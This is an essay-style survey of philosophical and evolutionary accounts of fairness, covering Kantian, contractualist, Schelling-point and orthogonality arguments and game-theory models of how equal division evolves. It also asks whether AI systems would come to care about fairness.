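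The test identifies one central kind of unfairness, making an exception of oneself. A passenger who dodges the fare relies on other passengers to pay, because no buses would run if everybody dodged it. But the test is less useful for deciding how to divide things. The two fruit pickers, one of whom filled seven of the ten baskets, could share equally or in proportion to work, and either policy could be a universal law.

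An agent indifferent to others can reject the second step. Kant's test shows that the liar couldn't want everyone to lie, but the liar only wants to lie while other people keep telling the truth, and that plan contains no contradiction. An agent so powerful that it will never need help might pass the fourth step with a policy of never helping others.

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tried to show that agents cannot consistently value only themselves. People can step back from their desires, so they need a reason before they act on one. They find reasons in how they see themselves, for example as a parent or a doctor. These roles depend on what Korsgaard calls humanity, the capacity to choose one's own ends. Anyone who acts for reasons depends on this capacity as the source of those reasons, and so must value it. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words,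 are not private mental objects, so the humanity of others also gives one reasons.

Many readers have resisted this argument. In a later paper, Korsgaard reports that they could not see why the source of all value must itself be valuable, or why a person couldn't value only their own humanity. An indifferent agent can value its own humanity and refuse to value everyone else's. For example, a negotiator may understand that hunger gives the other side a reason to want bread, and treat this as a fact to exploit.

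Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised a more general objection to deriving morality from what it takes to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being that doesn't care whether it counts as an agent. Similarly, someone who doesn't try to checkmate the opponent may not really be playing chess, but that gives them no reason to play. Some of Korsgaard's allies reply that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends their general approach but suggests that they have misidentified the source of its authority. Their reply also works only if the inescapable kind of agency is the rich kind that Korsgaard describes, but a chess program chooses moves and plans ahead without any view of its own identity.

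### Terms that people could agree to

Contractualists work out which terms are fair by asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, what talents they will have, or what they will want from life. Each person tries to do well for themselves, but they can't favour their own position because they don't know what it is.

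The veil removes the advantage that gave the landowner 8 and the labourer 2 in Nash's solution. People who don't know which of the two they will be can't use the land as a threat. If they want to make the smaller share as large as possible, they will choose 5 each.

Rawls argued that people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties, and then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off and everyone had a fair chance at the better positions. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device earlier, thought that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose that a society of three people can choose between these arrangements, and that the numbers measure how well off each person would be:

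| Arrangement | Worst off | Middle | Best off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 15 | 30 | 19 |
| C | 8 | 30 | 40 | 26 |

Rawls's rule selects B, because the worst-off person under B does better than anyone under A. Harsanyi's rule selects C, and neither rule selects equality. Rawls thought that people would not gamble when so much was at stake, while Harsanyi thought that much caution was irrational. So careful reasoners can use nearly the same thought experiment and still disagree about what is fair.

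An indifferent agent can decline to go behind the veil. Selfish people have a reason to agree on fair rules while they don't know their own positions, but that reason can disappear once they do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), a dialogue about sharing a pie, describes a group who may have been poisoned and don't have enough antidote for everyone. Before anyone has symptoms, they can easily agree to treat people in the order in which they fall ill. When one dose remains and somebody falls ill, everyone else has a strong incentive to withhold it. The landowner already knows who owns the land, and so is in a similar position from the start. Rawls assumed that citizens have a sense of justice and used the veil to work out what it requires of them, not to persuade people who are indifferent to fairness.

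In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people know who they are instead of choosing behind a veil. They compare the objections that different people would have, and look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If an 8:2 split leaves the labourer hungry and an equal split costs the landowner only some luxuries, the labourer has the stronger objection. Critics reply that the word "reasonably" already contains a standard of fairness. The picker who filled seven baskets can plausibly object to equal shares, and the other picker, who has a child to feed, can plausibly object to shares by merit. Scanlon's theory also starts from a wish to be able to justify oneself to others. An agent without this wish can refuse to begin, even if it can predict exactly what others would object to.

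### The Bedrock of Fairness

Rawls and Scanlon both idealise the people who have to agree, but Yudkowsky's dialogue does not. Xannon, Yancy and Zaire meet in a forest clearing and find a blueberry pie, which all three want to divide fairly. Yancy proposes a third each. Zaire is hungry and thinks a fair division is half for Zaire and a quarter for each of the others. Xannon also favours thirds, but suggests averaging the three opinions as a fair way to settle the dispute. Zaire would then get 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each.

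Zaire objects that only two theories of fairness are in dispute, and that the average gives Xannon's theory twice as much weight as Zaire's because two people hold it. Counting each theory once would give Zaire five twelfths of the pie. Zaire also considers their own theory a hundred times as good as the other, and weighting it that way would give Zaire almost half. The three would need another procedure to settle the weights, and they could disagree about that one too.

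Yancy objects that averaging rewards greed. If Zaire had claimed the whole pie, the average would have given Zaire five ninths. One commenter pointed out that the others could defend themselves by copying Zaire. If all three claim half for themselves and a quarter for each of the others, the average is a third each.

Yancy also denies that agreement is enough to make a division fair. If the three had grown up in a society that believed men should get twice as much pie as women, none of them would dispute an unequal split, but Yancy thinks it would still be unfair. Yancy concludes that fairness is symmetry, whether or not anyone accepts it. Zaire replies that in that case Yancy should just say "equal division" and leave out the word "fair", and they never settle the matter.

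The dialogue makes a good case that a fair procedure cannot rest on agreement alone. Any procedure for combining opinions has to weight them, and weighting them equally already applies a standard of fairness. People cannot avoid this problem by looking for a standard that everyone accepts. Yudkowsky argues in the comments that whenever one mind takes a fact as a reason to value something, another possible mind would take it as a reason to value the opposite.

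It makes a weaker case for equal thirds. Yudkowsky meant Zaire's claim as simple greed, but several readers took the hunger seriously. One noted that giving everyone on Earth an equal portion of insulin would not be fair. Another asked what the three should do if they had all been poisoned and the only antidote was a whole pie.

In a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky compares the equal split to a result in arithmetic. Nothing relevant distinguishes the three people, so working out a fair division means dividing by three. The axioms of arithmetic specify what people mean when they talk about numbers, and he thinks something similar does this for fairness. Someone who rejects the axioms is talking about something else and hasn't shown that the results are wrong.

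On this account, people may disagree about a harder case for any of three reasons. They may reason badly from shared axioms, for instance by insisting on equal thirds when there is only enough pie to keep one person alive. They may have the facts wrong, such as thinking there are two pies. Or they may use the word "fair" for different things. Better reasoning can correct bad logic and false beliefs, but it can't make people want the same thing.

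In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) agreed about the pie but objected that logic doesn't supply its own starting points. He thinks the axioms of morality come from the biology of conscious social animals. One of his readers replied that Yudkowsky could accept much of this, because biology can explain why humans care about fairness even if it isn't what makes a division fair. On either view, an agent with a different history could work out what follows from human axioms of fairness and still not care about being fair, just as a mathematician can prove theorems about a geometry that doesn't describe physical space. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which makes no error about fairness because it doesn't use fairness to choose what to do.

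### Schelling goodness

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) looks for common ground between very different minds by asking what answer they would give if they were all trying to give the same one.

His model is a coordination game of the kind that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow but haven't said where or when, and they can't contact each other. Many people would choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. They can be more confident in this choice if each knows that the other is also guessing, and more confident still if ten strangers are trying to join them. As more people take part, the most common answer becomes easier to predict. This makes people more willing to go there, which makes it a safer choice.

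Critch applies the same idea to moral questions with two possible answers, "good" and "bad". Each participant answers separately and tries to give the group's most common answer, knowing that everyone else is doing the same. The winning answer can differ from what people do. Where Critch grew up, people in some communities would all have answered that sex before marriage is bad, although most of them were having it.

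Critch then expands the group to include the members of all plausible intelligent civilizations. They share no landmarks, history or biology, so they can't rely on anything like the Eiffel Tower. But they know they all come from civilizations that survived and grew. He therefore looks for norms that help groups survive and grow at every scale, from the parts of an organism to a community of civilizations. Larger civilizations contain more of the beings who answer, so norms that help civilizations grow carry more weight.

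His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from an agent without permission in a way that makes control over resources unpredictable. Any group with plans and supplies needs some of those supplies to stay where it put them, so we can easily see how a norm against stealing would help. A successful civilization that openly holds that stealing is good is much harder to imagine, because its members would spend so much on guarding their things. Critch thinks that intelligent beings would notice this difference, expect others to notice it, and therefore converge on the view that stealing is bad. The argument also applies between groups, because civilizations that steal from each other can't easily form a larger one.

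Calling stealing bad in this sense means only that it counts against a plan, and other considerations may outweigh it.

#### What it implies about fairness and motivation

Critch doesn't say how to divide things. He argues that mutually beneficial trade is good in his sense, but the landowner and the labourer both gain from an 8:2 split, and both would gain from 7:3. He also thinks bargaining and consent are better than seizing resources. This would count against a landowner who had driven the labourer's family off the land, but it doesn't settle what share the labourer should get.

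One could extend Critch's method to dividing an unearned windfall. Equality is again the likely answer, because "split it unequally" doesn't specify who gets more. When the parties differ in work or need, there are short arguments both for merit (it encourages work) and for need (it keeps members alive), and it isn't obvious which one everyone would expect everyone else to choose. Critch also warns that simple arguments can mislead. If most civilizations have a complicated reason for the opposite answer, those that don't understand it may guess wrong.

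Critch distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and following a norm. A norm could be the winning answer even if only 1% of beings followed it and the other 99% had no norm on the subject. He accepts that knowing the answer doesn't make anyone act on it, and says that it won't necessarily control AI systems. But he gives reasons to take such norms into account. An agent that follows them is easier to cooperate with, avoids damaging conflicts, and may help its civilization look like a promising partner to others. These reasons are instrumental, so they are weakest for an agent powerful enough to do without partners. One commenter suggested that most beings, if asked whether to follow their own morality or the cosmic answer, would converge on following their own.

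#### Whether the answers reflect human civilization

Critch considers the objection that people who imagine this vast population are only projecting their own intuitions onto aliens. He replies that the argument depends on what any civilization needs to function and which norms help civilizations grow, not on guesses about what aliens value. As a further safeguard against projection, he recommends looking for cases where the method contradicts local opinion. For example, he suspects that the cosmic answer favours acknowledging that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, a view he thinks many people today would reject.

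A commenter doubted that stealing would be an important question for every civilization. When using AI agents to write software, the commenter often stops an agent that has gone wrong and takes back its resources. The commenter argued that a civilization of agents all serving one central superintelligence might do the same everywhere. It might think "stealing" is good because asking permission wastes resources, or never consider the matter. Critch replied that he had started from a mathematical description of agents, not from a human concern about theft. While working on it, he noticed that wherever agents persist, there are tendencies to respect their boundaries. He added that the thought experiment assumes civilizations want to converge, and that real ones need not.

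Another commenter suggested that a warlike civilization would call stealing from insiders bad and stealing from outsiders good. Critch replied that stealing from outsiders is the same act on a larger scale, between groups that are members of something larger. This is persuasive if civilizations often meet and need one another, but less so if one of them can absorb the rest.

His replies deal better with projection in the answers than with projection in the choice of questions. This is a particular problem for fairness, which is useful only when separate parties make competing claims. A civilization of agents with the same aims might allocate resources purely by where they did the most good, and have no use for the idea of a fair share.

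### Intelligence without concern for fairness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, a system could be a better moral philosopher than any human and still care only about paperclips. The main argument for the thesis is that planning requires both beliefs about what would happen and a way of ranking the results. Better reasoning improves the beliefs, but the same beliefs can be combined with different rankings. For example, a proposer in the ultimatum game who understands fairness can use that knowledge to find the lowest offer the responder will accept.

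The thesis covers which minds are possible but not how likely each one is. When Yudkowsky listed it among his reasons to worry about AI, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed the stronger premise that AI systems have a substantial chance of being dangerously un-nice. The thesis therefore leaves open whether real systems will come to care about fairness, which depends on how people build and train them.

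In his version of the thesis, Yudkowsky denies moral internalism, the view that moral judgement motivates by itself, so anyone who sincerely judges an act unfair has at least some motivation to avoid it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a wish to do what is right.

A player who keeps all 10 in the dictator game and says "I know it's unfair, but I don't care" looks like a counterexample to internalism. Internalists commonly reply that the player may feel a slight pull towards sharing that greed outweighs, or may mean only that other people would call the division unfair. The philosopher Michael Smith supported internalism by pointing out that when good people change their moral views, their motivation reliably changes too. Someone who comes to believe in merit rather than equality will start wanting to give the harder-working fruit picker $7. Externalists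 can explain this change by saying that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this explanation attributes the wrong motive to good people, because they should care about the picker and not merely about doing right.

Internalism would not refute the orthogonality thesis, however. If sincere moral judgement always brings motivation, a system that predicts every human verdict about fairness without any motivation to be fair isn't making moral judgements, but it is no less intelligent as a result. To show that intelligence leads to intrinsic fairness, one would also have to show that an intelligent agent must make moral judgements of its own. Kant and Korsgaard tried to show something like this, but an indifferent agent could resist both arguments.

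### Evolutionary debunking

Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the claim that people have discovered what is fair. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

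Evolutionary debunkers argue that natural selection strongly shaped human values, whether or not those values were true. If people resent small shares because ancestors who did so ended up with more food and better partners, they would resent them even if small shares weren't really unfair. Widespread agreement about fairness would then be weak evidence that people had discovered a truth about it. Joyce argues that selection for cooperation explains moral values without any need for moral truths. Sharon Street argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the values that helped people reproduce were also the true ones.

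These arguments are aimed at moral realism in the strong sense, the view that some things are right or wrong independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists have several replies:

- **The argument proves too much.** Selection also shaped people's senses and their ability to count, but few people conclude that they know nothing about trees or numbers. Debunkers answer that an animal that miscounts lions is likely to die, so the truth about lions helps to explain why counting evolved. They see no similar role for the truth about fairness.
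- **Reasoning can go beyond its origins.** Selection didn't favour an understanding of prime numbers as such, but people reached one by using abilities that evolved for other purposes. They might correct their moral intuitions in the same way. The difficulty is that mathematicians can check a proof, while moral reasoners usually check one intuition against others with the same evolutionary origin.
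- **Some values survive.** Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good, which selection had little reason to favour. But impartial concern is not the same as fairness. It may recommend giving the whole pie to whoever would enjoy it most.
- **Selection may have led people roughly the right way.** If survival and cooperation are in fact good, then values that promoted them will be partly correct, and the match is no coincidence. Debunkers object that this reply assumes a moral truth in order to defend moral knowledge.

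Street's own solution is to deny that moral truth is independent of people's attitudes. Nobody thinks that evolution or history debunks etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what counts as polite. If attitudes also settle what is fair, people can learn what is fair by reflecting carefully on their own values. But beings that evolved differently could then reflect just as carefully and correctly reach a different answer, so accepting this solution means giving up the comparison with prime numbers.

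The debunking argument has less force against Kant and Korsgaard, who try to derive morality from what it is to act for reasons and rely less on intuitions about particular cases. It also has little force against Critch, who uses selection to predict what civilizations would say and doesn't claim that their answers are true independently of minds. And the argument depends on the claim that selection produced human intuitions about fairness. If people mostly learn those intuitions from parents and playmates, a debunker would have to show that upbringing is an equally poor guide to moral truth.

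## The case that human evolution produced the sense of fairness

Evolutionary debunkers assume that natural selection shaped people's intuitions about fairness, but at first sight selection should have worked against those intuitions. An animal that refuses a small share of food because another got more goes hungry, and one that gives food to an unrelated animal helps a competitor. According to The Conversation's *The human race evolved to be fair for selfish reasons*, biologists find human fairness surprising because selection normally favours behaviour that helps an individual or its relatives survive and reproduce. An evolutionary explanation of fairness therefore needs a later benefit that outweighs the immediate loss.

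### A reputation for refusing low offers

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may get better offers from other people later. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) examined whether selection would favour rejection for this reason by simulating a population whose members don't reason. Each player inherits the share it offers as a proposer and the smallest share it accepts as a responder. Players meet at random and play both roles. Those who earn more leave more offspring, who inherit their parent's two values with small random changes.

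When proposers knew nothing about responders, the population ended up with very low offers and very low demands. A simpler version of the model, with only one high and one low offer, shows why. Suppose everyone makes high offers and rejects low ones. A newcomer who makes high offers but would accept anything does as well as the rest, because nobody makes a low offer. The number of these players can therefore rise by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who make low offers earn more than anyone else and take over.

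The result changed when proposers could sometimes find out which offers a responder had accepted before. Proposers then offered less to players who had accepted low offers, so accepting a low offer reduced what a player was offered later. In simulations with 100 players, each proposing about 50 times per generation, average offers and demands rose to nearly half if enough players heard about each accepted deal. This didn't require the same two players to meet twice.

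The equal split depends partly on an assumption about the players. Nowak and colleagues included only players who demand no more as responders than they would keep as proposers. They acknowledge that if this restriction were removed and proposers knew exactly what each responder would accept, responders would get almost the whole sum. Yudkowsky's responder who predictably rejects everything below $9 succeeds for the same reason.

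*Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) raised a different problem, which is that proposers might avoid responders they know to be demanding, so a tough reputation could do a responder more harm than good. In the paper's model, players know nothing about each other. Each inherits an offer and a demand, but the amounts they actually offer and demand vary randomly around those numbers. A proposer who offers only the usual minimum is therefore sometimes refused, so selection favours somewhat higher offers. Demands also rose when a rejection led to another round at least 80% of the time, because responders could wait for a better offer. When another round was almost certain, responders sometimes evolved to demand more than they would have offered themselves.

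### Partners who can leave

In 2013, Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued that humans are fair because of partner choice, the selection that arises when individuals can leave bad cooperators for better ones. People who take too much lose their partners, and people who take too little keep their partners but get less than they could have had elsewhere. Selection therefore favours those who take about as much as their partners could get from someone else.

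Being able to change partners can lead to equal shares. Suppose two foragers can get 10 units of food together, and one of them, by chance, controls the food and offers the other an amount s. The other can refuse and find a new partner, but loses the equivalent of 0.5 units in the search. In the new partnership, either forager is equally likely to control the food. If everyone offers s, the forager who left will get 10 − s half of the time and s the other half, which averages 5 whatever s is. Leaving is therefore worth 4.5, so the first forager has to offer at least that much. The easier it is to find a new partner, the closer the offer has to be to half. Physical strength doesn't change this, so long as weaker foragers can get away from a strong one who takes too much.

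The calculation assumes that people change roles. If the same individuals always control the food, a forager who refuses s will get s again from the next partner and be worse off for having searched, so those in control can keep lowering their offers. Partner choice thus leads to equality among people who can trade roles, but it may do little for a labourer who will never own land.

It can also explain why people reward merit. If the fruit picker who filled seven of the ten baskets could have filled seven alone, they would earn more by leaving any partnership that paid less than $7. People who are willing to pay others according to their contribution keep good partners from leaving.

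Fairness based on need requires another explanation, and insurance is one candidate. The economist Ken Binmore argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that fairness evolved because animals that share food insure themselves against hunger. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) gives an example. Two hunter-gatherers belong to a group that shares and two belong to a group that doesn't. In each pair, one has a lucky day and the other finds nothing. The lucky sharer gives some food away, which is a small loss because the last part of a big haul is worth less than the first. The unlucky sharer survives and returns the favour when their luck reverses. In the other pair, the unlucky forager starves first, and the lucky one starves later because there is no one to help.

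#### Foraging together

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks human ancestors were under unusually strong pressure to find and keep partners. Other great apes get most of their food on their own, but Engelmann and Tomasello (2019), in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, propose that humans at some point became obligate collaborative foragers, meaning they had to work together to eat. Each forager wanted to get as much food as possible but also needed to keep partners willing to forage again the next day, and dividing the food fairly was a way to do both.

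Working together may also have changed how people saw each other. If one hunter drives an animal towards another who spears it, both can see that neither would have caught it alone and that they could have swapped places. Each job also has the same requirements no matter who does it. Engelmann and Tomasello think that such experiences lead partners to regard one another as equally deserving of respect. This would explain why people find a small share insulting as well as unprofitable, and why they feel free to give nothing to someone who did no work. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments with children, who share more equally after working together than after a windfall.

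#### Protecting a partnership

The primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal compared how different species respond to unequal rewards. According to The Conversation, they concluded that animals protest most strongly about getting less if their species cooperates with individuals other than relatives and mates. Such protests would help an animal avoid partners who take advantage of it.

The benefit of refusing a larger share than a partner's is less obvious. Brosnan and de Waal suggest that it keeps the partner from becoming dissatisfied, which could lead to a fight or end a useful partnership. An individual has to foresee this and resist taking the larger share now. Brosnan and de Waal reported such refusals only in humans and chimpanzees. They thought that large brains helped humans develop the behaviour further, while language let reputations spread. In their view, humans seek equal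 rewards "for the sake of continued cooperation" and not for the sake of equality.

Other researchers dispute that any nonhuman animal objects to unequal rewards as such. If the critics are right, Brosnan and de Waal lose their evidence that fairness developed gradually among cooperative species, though they could still be right about its benefit to humans.

### Dividing a cake

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that selection can lead to equal division even among individuals with no idea of fairness. In his model, two players each demand a share of a cake at the same time, without talking to each other. Each gets what they demanded if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake; otherwise, neither gets anything. Players can be modest and demand 1/3, fair and demand 1/2, or greedy and demand 2/3.

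| Own demand | Share from a modest partner | Share from a fair partner | Share from a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (modest) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (fair) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 (greedy) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Players meet at random. They leave offspring in proportion to the cake they get, and their offspring make the same demand they did. When everyone is fair and demands 1/2, everyone gets 1/2. A modest newcomer gets only 1/3 and a greedy one gets nothing, so neither can spread and the fair population is stable.

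A population split evenly between modest and greedy players is also stable. Modest players always get 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from each other, which also averages 1/3. If greedy players became more common, they would meet each other more often, earn less than 1/3 and decline again. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones. This averages 1/4, so fair newcomers die out. The population wastes a third of its cake, but no individual could get more by changing its demand.

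The outcome depends on the initial mix of players. A fair player gets nothing from greedy partners and half from everyone else, so it averages (1 − g)/2, where g is the proportion of greedy players. This exceeds a modest player's 1/3 only if fewer than a third of players are greedy. All three types do equally well if half of the players are modest, a third are greedy and a sixth are fair, but a small change from that mix can send the population towards either outcome.

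#### How often fairness wins

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated a game in which players divide ten dimes. The simulations started from random mixtures of demands, and players dealt either with random partners or only with their neighbours.

| Final population | Random partners (100,000 runs) | Neighbours (10,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% | 99.7% |
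| Some demand 4 and others 6 | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Some demand 3 and others 7 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Some demand 2 and others 8 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Some demand 1 and others 9 | 0.04% | 0% |

With random partners, the fair outcome was the most common, and most unequal outcomes were close to equal. When Alexander and Skyrms let players divide the money more coarsely or more finely, between 57% and 63% of runs ended in equal division. These percentages are based on the assumption that every starting mixture is equally likely, but nobody knows which mixtures real populations started from.

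Random experiments will eventually move a population from an unequal outcome to the fair one. The economist Peyton Young proved that if experiments are rare, a population will spend nearly all of its time at equal division in the long run. But the move to equal division may take an extremely long time. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of 4 and 6, at least 1,334 of the players who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time.

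#### When like meets like

Fair players do much better if players tend to meet their own kind. Suppose that a player meets its own type for certain in a fraction e of its encounters and a random member of the population in the rest. Greedy players now waste more encounters on each other, so their numbers fall until they again average 1/3, the same as modest players. At that point, half of a greedy player's encounters are with modest partners. A rare fair newcomer meets modest partners just as often, and it also meets its own kind in a fraction e of its encounters. It gets 1/2 each time, so its average is

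1/4 + e/2

This is more than 1/3 when e is above 1/6, and fair players can then invade. That is consistent with the simulations in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998), where the mixture of modest and greedy players virtually disappeared once e reached 0.2.

In Alexander and Skyrms's neighbour model, players tend to meet others with the same strategy because they copy those around them. Each of 10,000 players on a square grid plays with its eight nearest neighbours, then copies the most successful one if that neighbour did better than it did. Equal division took over after an average of about 16 generations, and it failed to do so only in runs that started with fewer than 17 players who demanded half.

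Fairness spreads outwards from small clusters. If a straight border separates players who demand 5 from a mixture of players who demand 4 and 6, a fair player in the second row behind the border gets 5 from each of its eight neighbours, for a total of 40. A greedy player at the border gets nothing from the three fair players it faces and at most 6 from each of its other five neighbours, for a total of at most 30. Fair players at the border therefore never copy greedy ones, but greedy players may copy them.

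### Whether the cake model explains real norms

People don't always bargain with their own type. A greedy player, for example, does best by seeking modest partners and avoiding other greedy ones. D'Arms and colleagues point out that most human bargaining takes place between acquaintances, who can use what they know about each other to choose a partner they can profit from. They built a model in which players can avoid their own type as well as seek it out, and concluded that the model undermines Skyrms's explanation.

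They also question how often human ancestors faced anything like the cake game. People rarely submit simultaneous demands to a referee who takes the cake away if they ask for too much. But the game might represent a wider range of situations. Two hunters may argue until the meat spoils, or fight over it and lose more than the meat is worth. They may also have to agree on shares before they can hunt together.

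Levy argues in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* that the cake-division models don't explain the egalitarian norms people actually have. The players in these models are identical, and nobody produced the cake. Most real sharing norms take account of who did the work, who is in need and what people will do with their shares. A model that included these differences might not favour equal division.

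Levy also objects to how the players learn. Researchers often interpret the models as describing culture, so that demands spread by imitation instead of reproduction. This works only if people copy whoever gets the most cake. But children also learn norms from their parents, adults copy prestigious people, and many people do what most others do. A population that conforms to the majority could settle on whichever demand was common at the start, while the outcome in one that follows leaders would depend on what a few leaders demand. When Levy wrote, nobody had tested whether equal division would survive if the models included these other ways of learning, and Levy thought it unlikely that it would. Researchers had added details such as social networks and new rules for imitation to later versions of the model, without checking that people learn morality by copying success.

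This second objection is weaker against a purely genetic version, since genes do spread by reproductive success. But many writers in this field think that genes alone can't explain the norms of present-day societies. The models support the narrower conclusion that groups of similar individuals can arrive at equal division without anyone intending it.

### Whether the pressures are specific to humans

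None of these models includes a specifically human feature. The players in the cake game could as easily be bacteria or computer programs. Nowak and colleagues write that their players end up with low offers whether they learn by trial and error, imitate each other or inherit their strategies. The effect of adding reputation is similarly general. Binmore's argument about insurance applies to any animal that shares food. Vallstrom argues that AI systems would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do if they met the conditions for evolution.

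This is a serious difficulty for the view that fairness depends on human evolution. If the models are right, any population under the same pressures would come to behave fairly. The models would then support the bargaining explanation as much as the evolutionary one, since selection would produce fair behavior in a population as foresight does in a rational negotiator.

One answer is that few species have faced these pressures. Individuals have to need partners, be able to leave them, hold fairly similar positions and know something about how others have behaved. Other apes mostly feed alone. Ants cooperate on a huge scale, but with close relatives, whose success also spreads their own genes. D'Arms and colleagues suggested checking the cake model against carnivores that hunt together. They found no research on this in a brief search, but noted that lions in nature documentaries usually don't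 share their prey equally. Hunting together is evidently not enough, perhaps because a lion that gets a small share has no better pride to join.

On this view, fairness depends on a kind of history that humans had and other species could have had. Beings elsewhere that foraged together and gossiped about their partners might have become fair too. An AI system might not, even if it evolved, because it might have little need for outside partners if it could copy itself to help with a task.

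### Fair behaviour and the motive behind it

Defenders of the evolutionary explanation can accept that many populations would come to behave fairly and still deny that those populations would care about fairness. Selection acts on what individuals do, and different inner causes can produce the same behaviour. People eat because they are hungry, but another creature could eat just as regularly by following a timetable. Similarly, selection might make one species fair by giving it anger and guilt, and another by giving it fixed habits or a talent for calculating the value of a reputation.

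D'Arms and colleagues similarly criticise Skyrms for explaining behaviour without describing the psychology that produces it. They suggest testing for a specialised mechanism by checking whether people behave in the expected way even when they gain nothing from it. Human fairness seems to pass this test. Among strangers who won't meet again, most people give something in the dictator game, and many reject low offers in the ultimatum game. A feeling that evolved for life in small groups could produce this behaviour, because it persists even when the partner is anonymous. But a habit formed in ordinary life, where people usually do meet again, could have the same effect.

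#### How a concern for equality could spread

*Egalitarianism and Evolution*, by the philosopher Christian Torsell, presents a model that includes motives explicitly. Players choose according to their preferences but reproduce according to how much they receive. Selfish players value only their own share, while inequity-averse players subtract from it a quarter of the difference between the two shares, whether they are ahead or behind. Pairs of players divide 10 units in each of 50 rounds, and each player can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Players start with random expectations about what their partner will demand, learn from what the partner does demand, and make the demand whose expected outcome they value most.

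Inequity-averse players received more than selfish ones, whichever type of partner they had. Two selfish players averaged 228 each over the 50 rounds. When a selfish player met an inequity-averse one, the selfish player averaged 223 and the inequity-averse player 236. Two inequity-averse players averaged 234 each. Inequity aversion therefore spreads from any starting proportion, and it took over in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations of 200 players each.

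A player who dislikes inequality is harder to push into a bad deal. If it gets 2.5 while its partner gets 7.5, it values that outcome at only 1.25, so it gives in only when it is nearly sure that its partner won't back down. Two such players settle on an even split sooner, after about three rounds instead of six, and waste less in failed bargaining. Unlike in some earlier models, players don't need to recognise each other's motives.

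Torsell's model shows how selection could favour players who really value equality, even though only material gains affect how many offspring they have. Torsell doesn't claim that human fairness evolved this way. The model contains only two types of player and one game, and the same preference might be a disadvantage in other games.

#### The accident of kindness

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the motive evolution gave humans depended on details of their brains and social lives. They begin with the fact that people wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe, and guess that human ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from those about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a model, and could work out what others would do by imagining being in their position. The imagined feelings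 weren't completely separate from the ancestor's own, so the ancestor also felt some of the other person's pain.

An AI system starts without a humanlike brain to reuse in this way. It has no pain signals, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. It could become very good at predicting what hurts people without having any reaction like a wince when they are hurt.

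Yudkowsky and Soares think timing mattered too, because human ancestors evolved friendship and goodwill when they needed allies but weren't yet clever enough to reason explicitly about alliances. If an alien species became good at mathematics before it lived in large groups, it might have evolved instincts that distinguish a relative who shares 50% of its genes from one who shares 12.5%, and formed all its other alliances by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares would be "saddened, not shocked" to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders such as humans. They still think kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

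Yudkowsky and Soares add that human biology alone didn't lead people to care about everyone. Many early societies showed no such concern, and the two writers say the Christian belief that God made all people played an important role in ending most slavery. The evolutionary accounts of fairness have a similar gap, because they explain why someone would be fair to possible partners more easily than why anyone would be fair to people they will never meet or need.

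Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their story about brains is a guess, and it concerns kindness more than fairness. Feeling another person's pain might lead someone to give them food, but it doesn't imply that both should get the same amount. It explains even less about why people resent getting a small share themselves. That resentment may require only the ability to notice that a partner has taken more, which many kinds of mind could have. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a stronger case that the motive to share with others is contingent than that resentment of a small share is.

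#### An agent that can calculate

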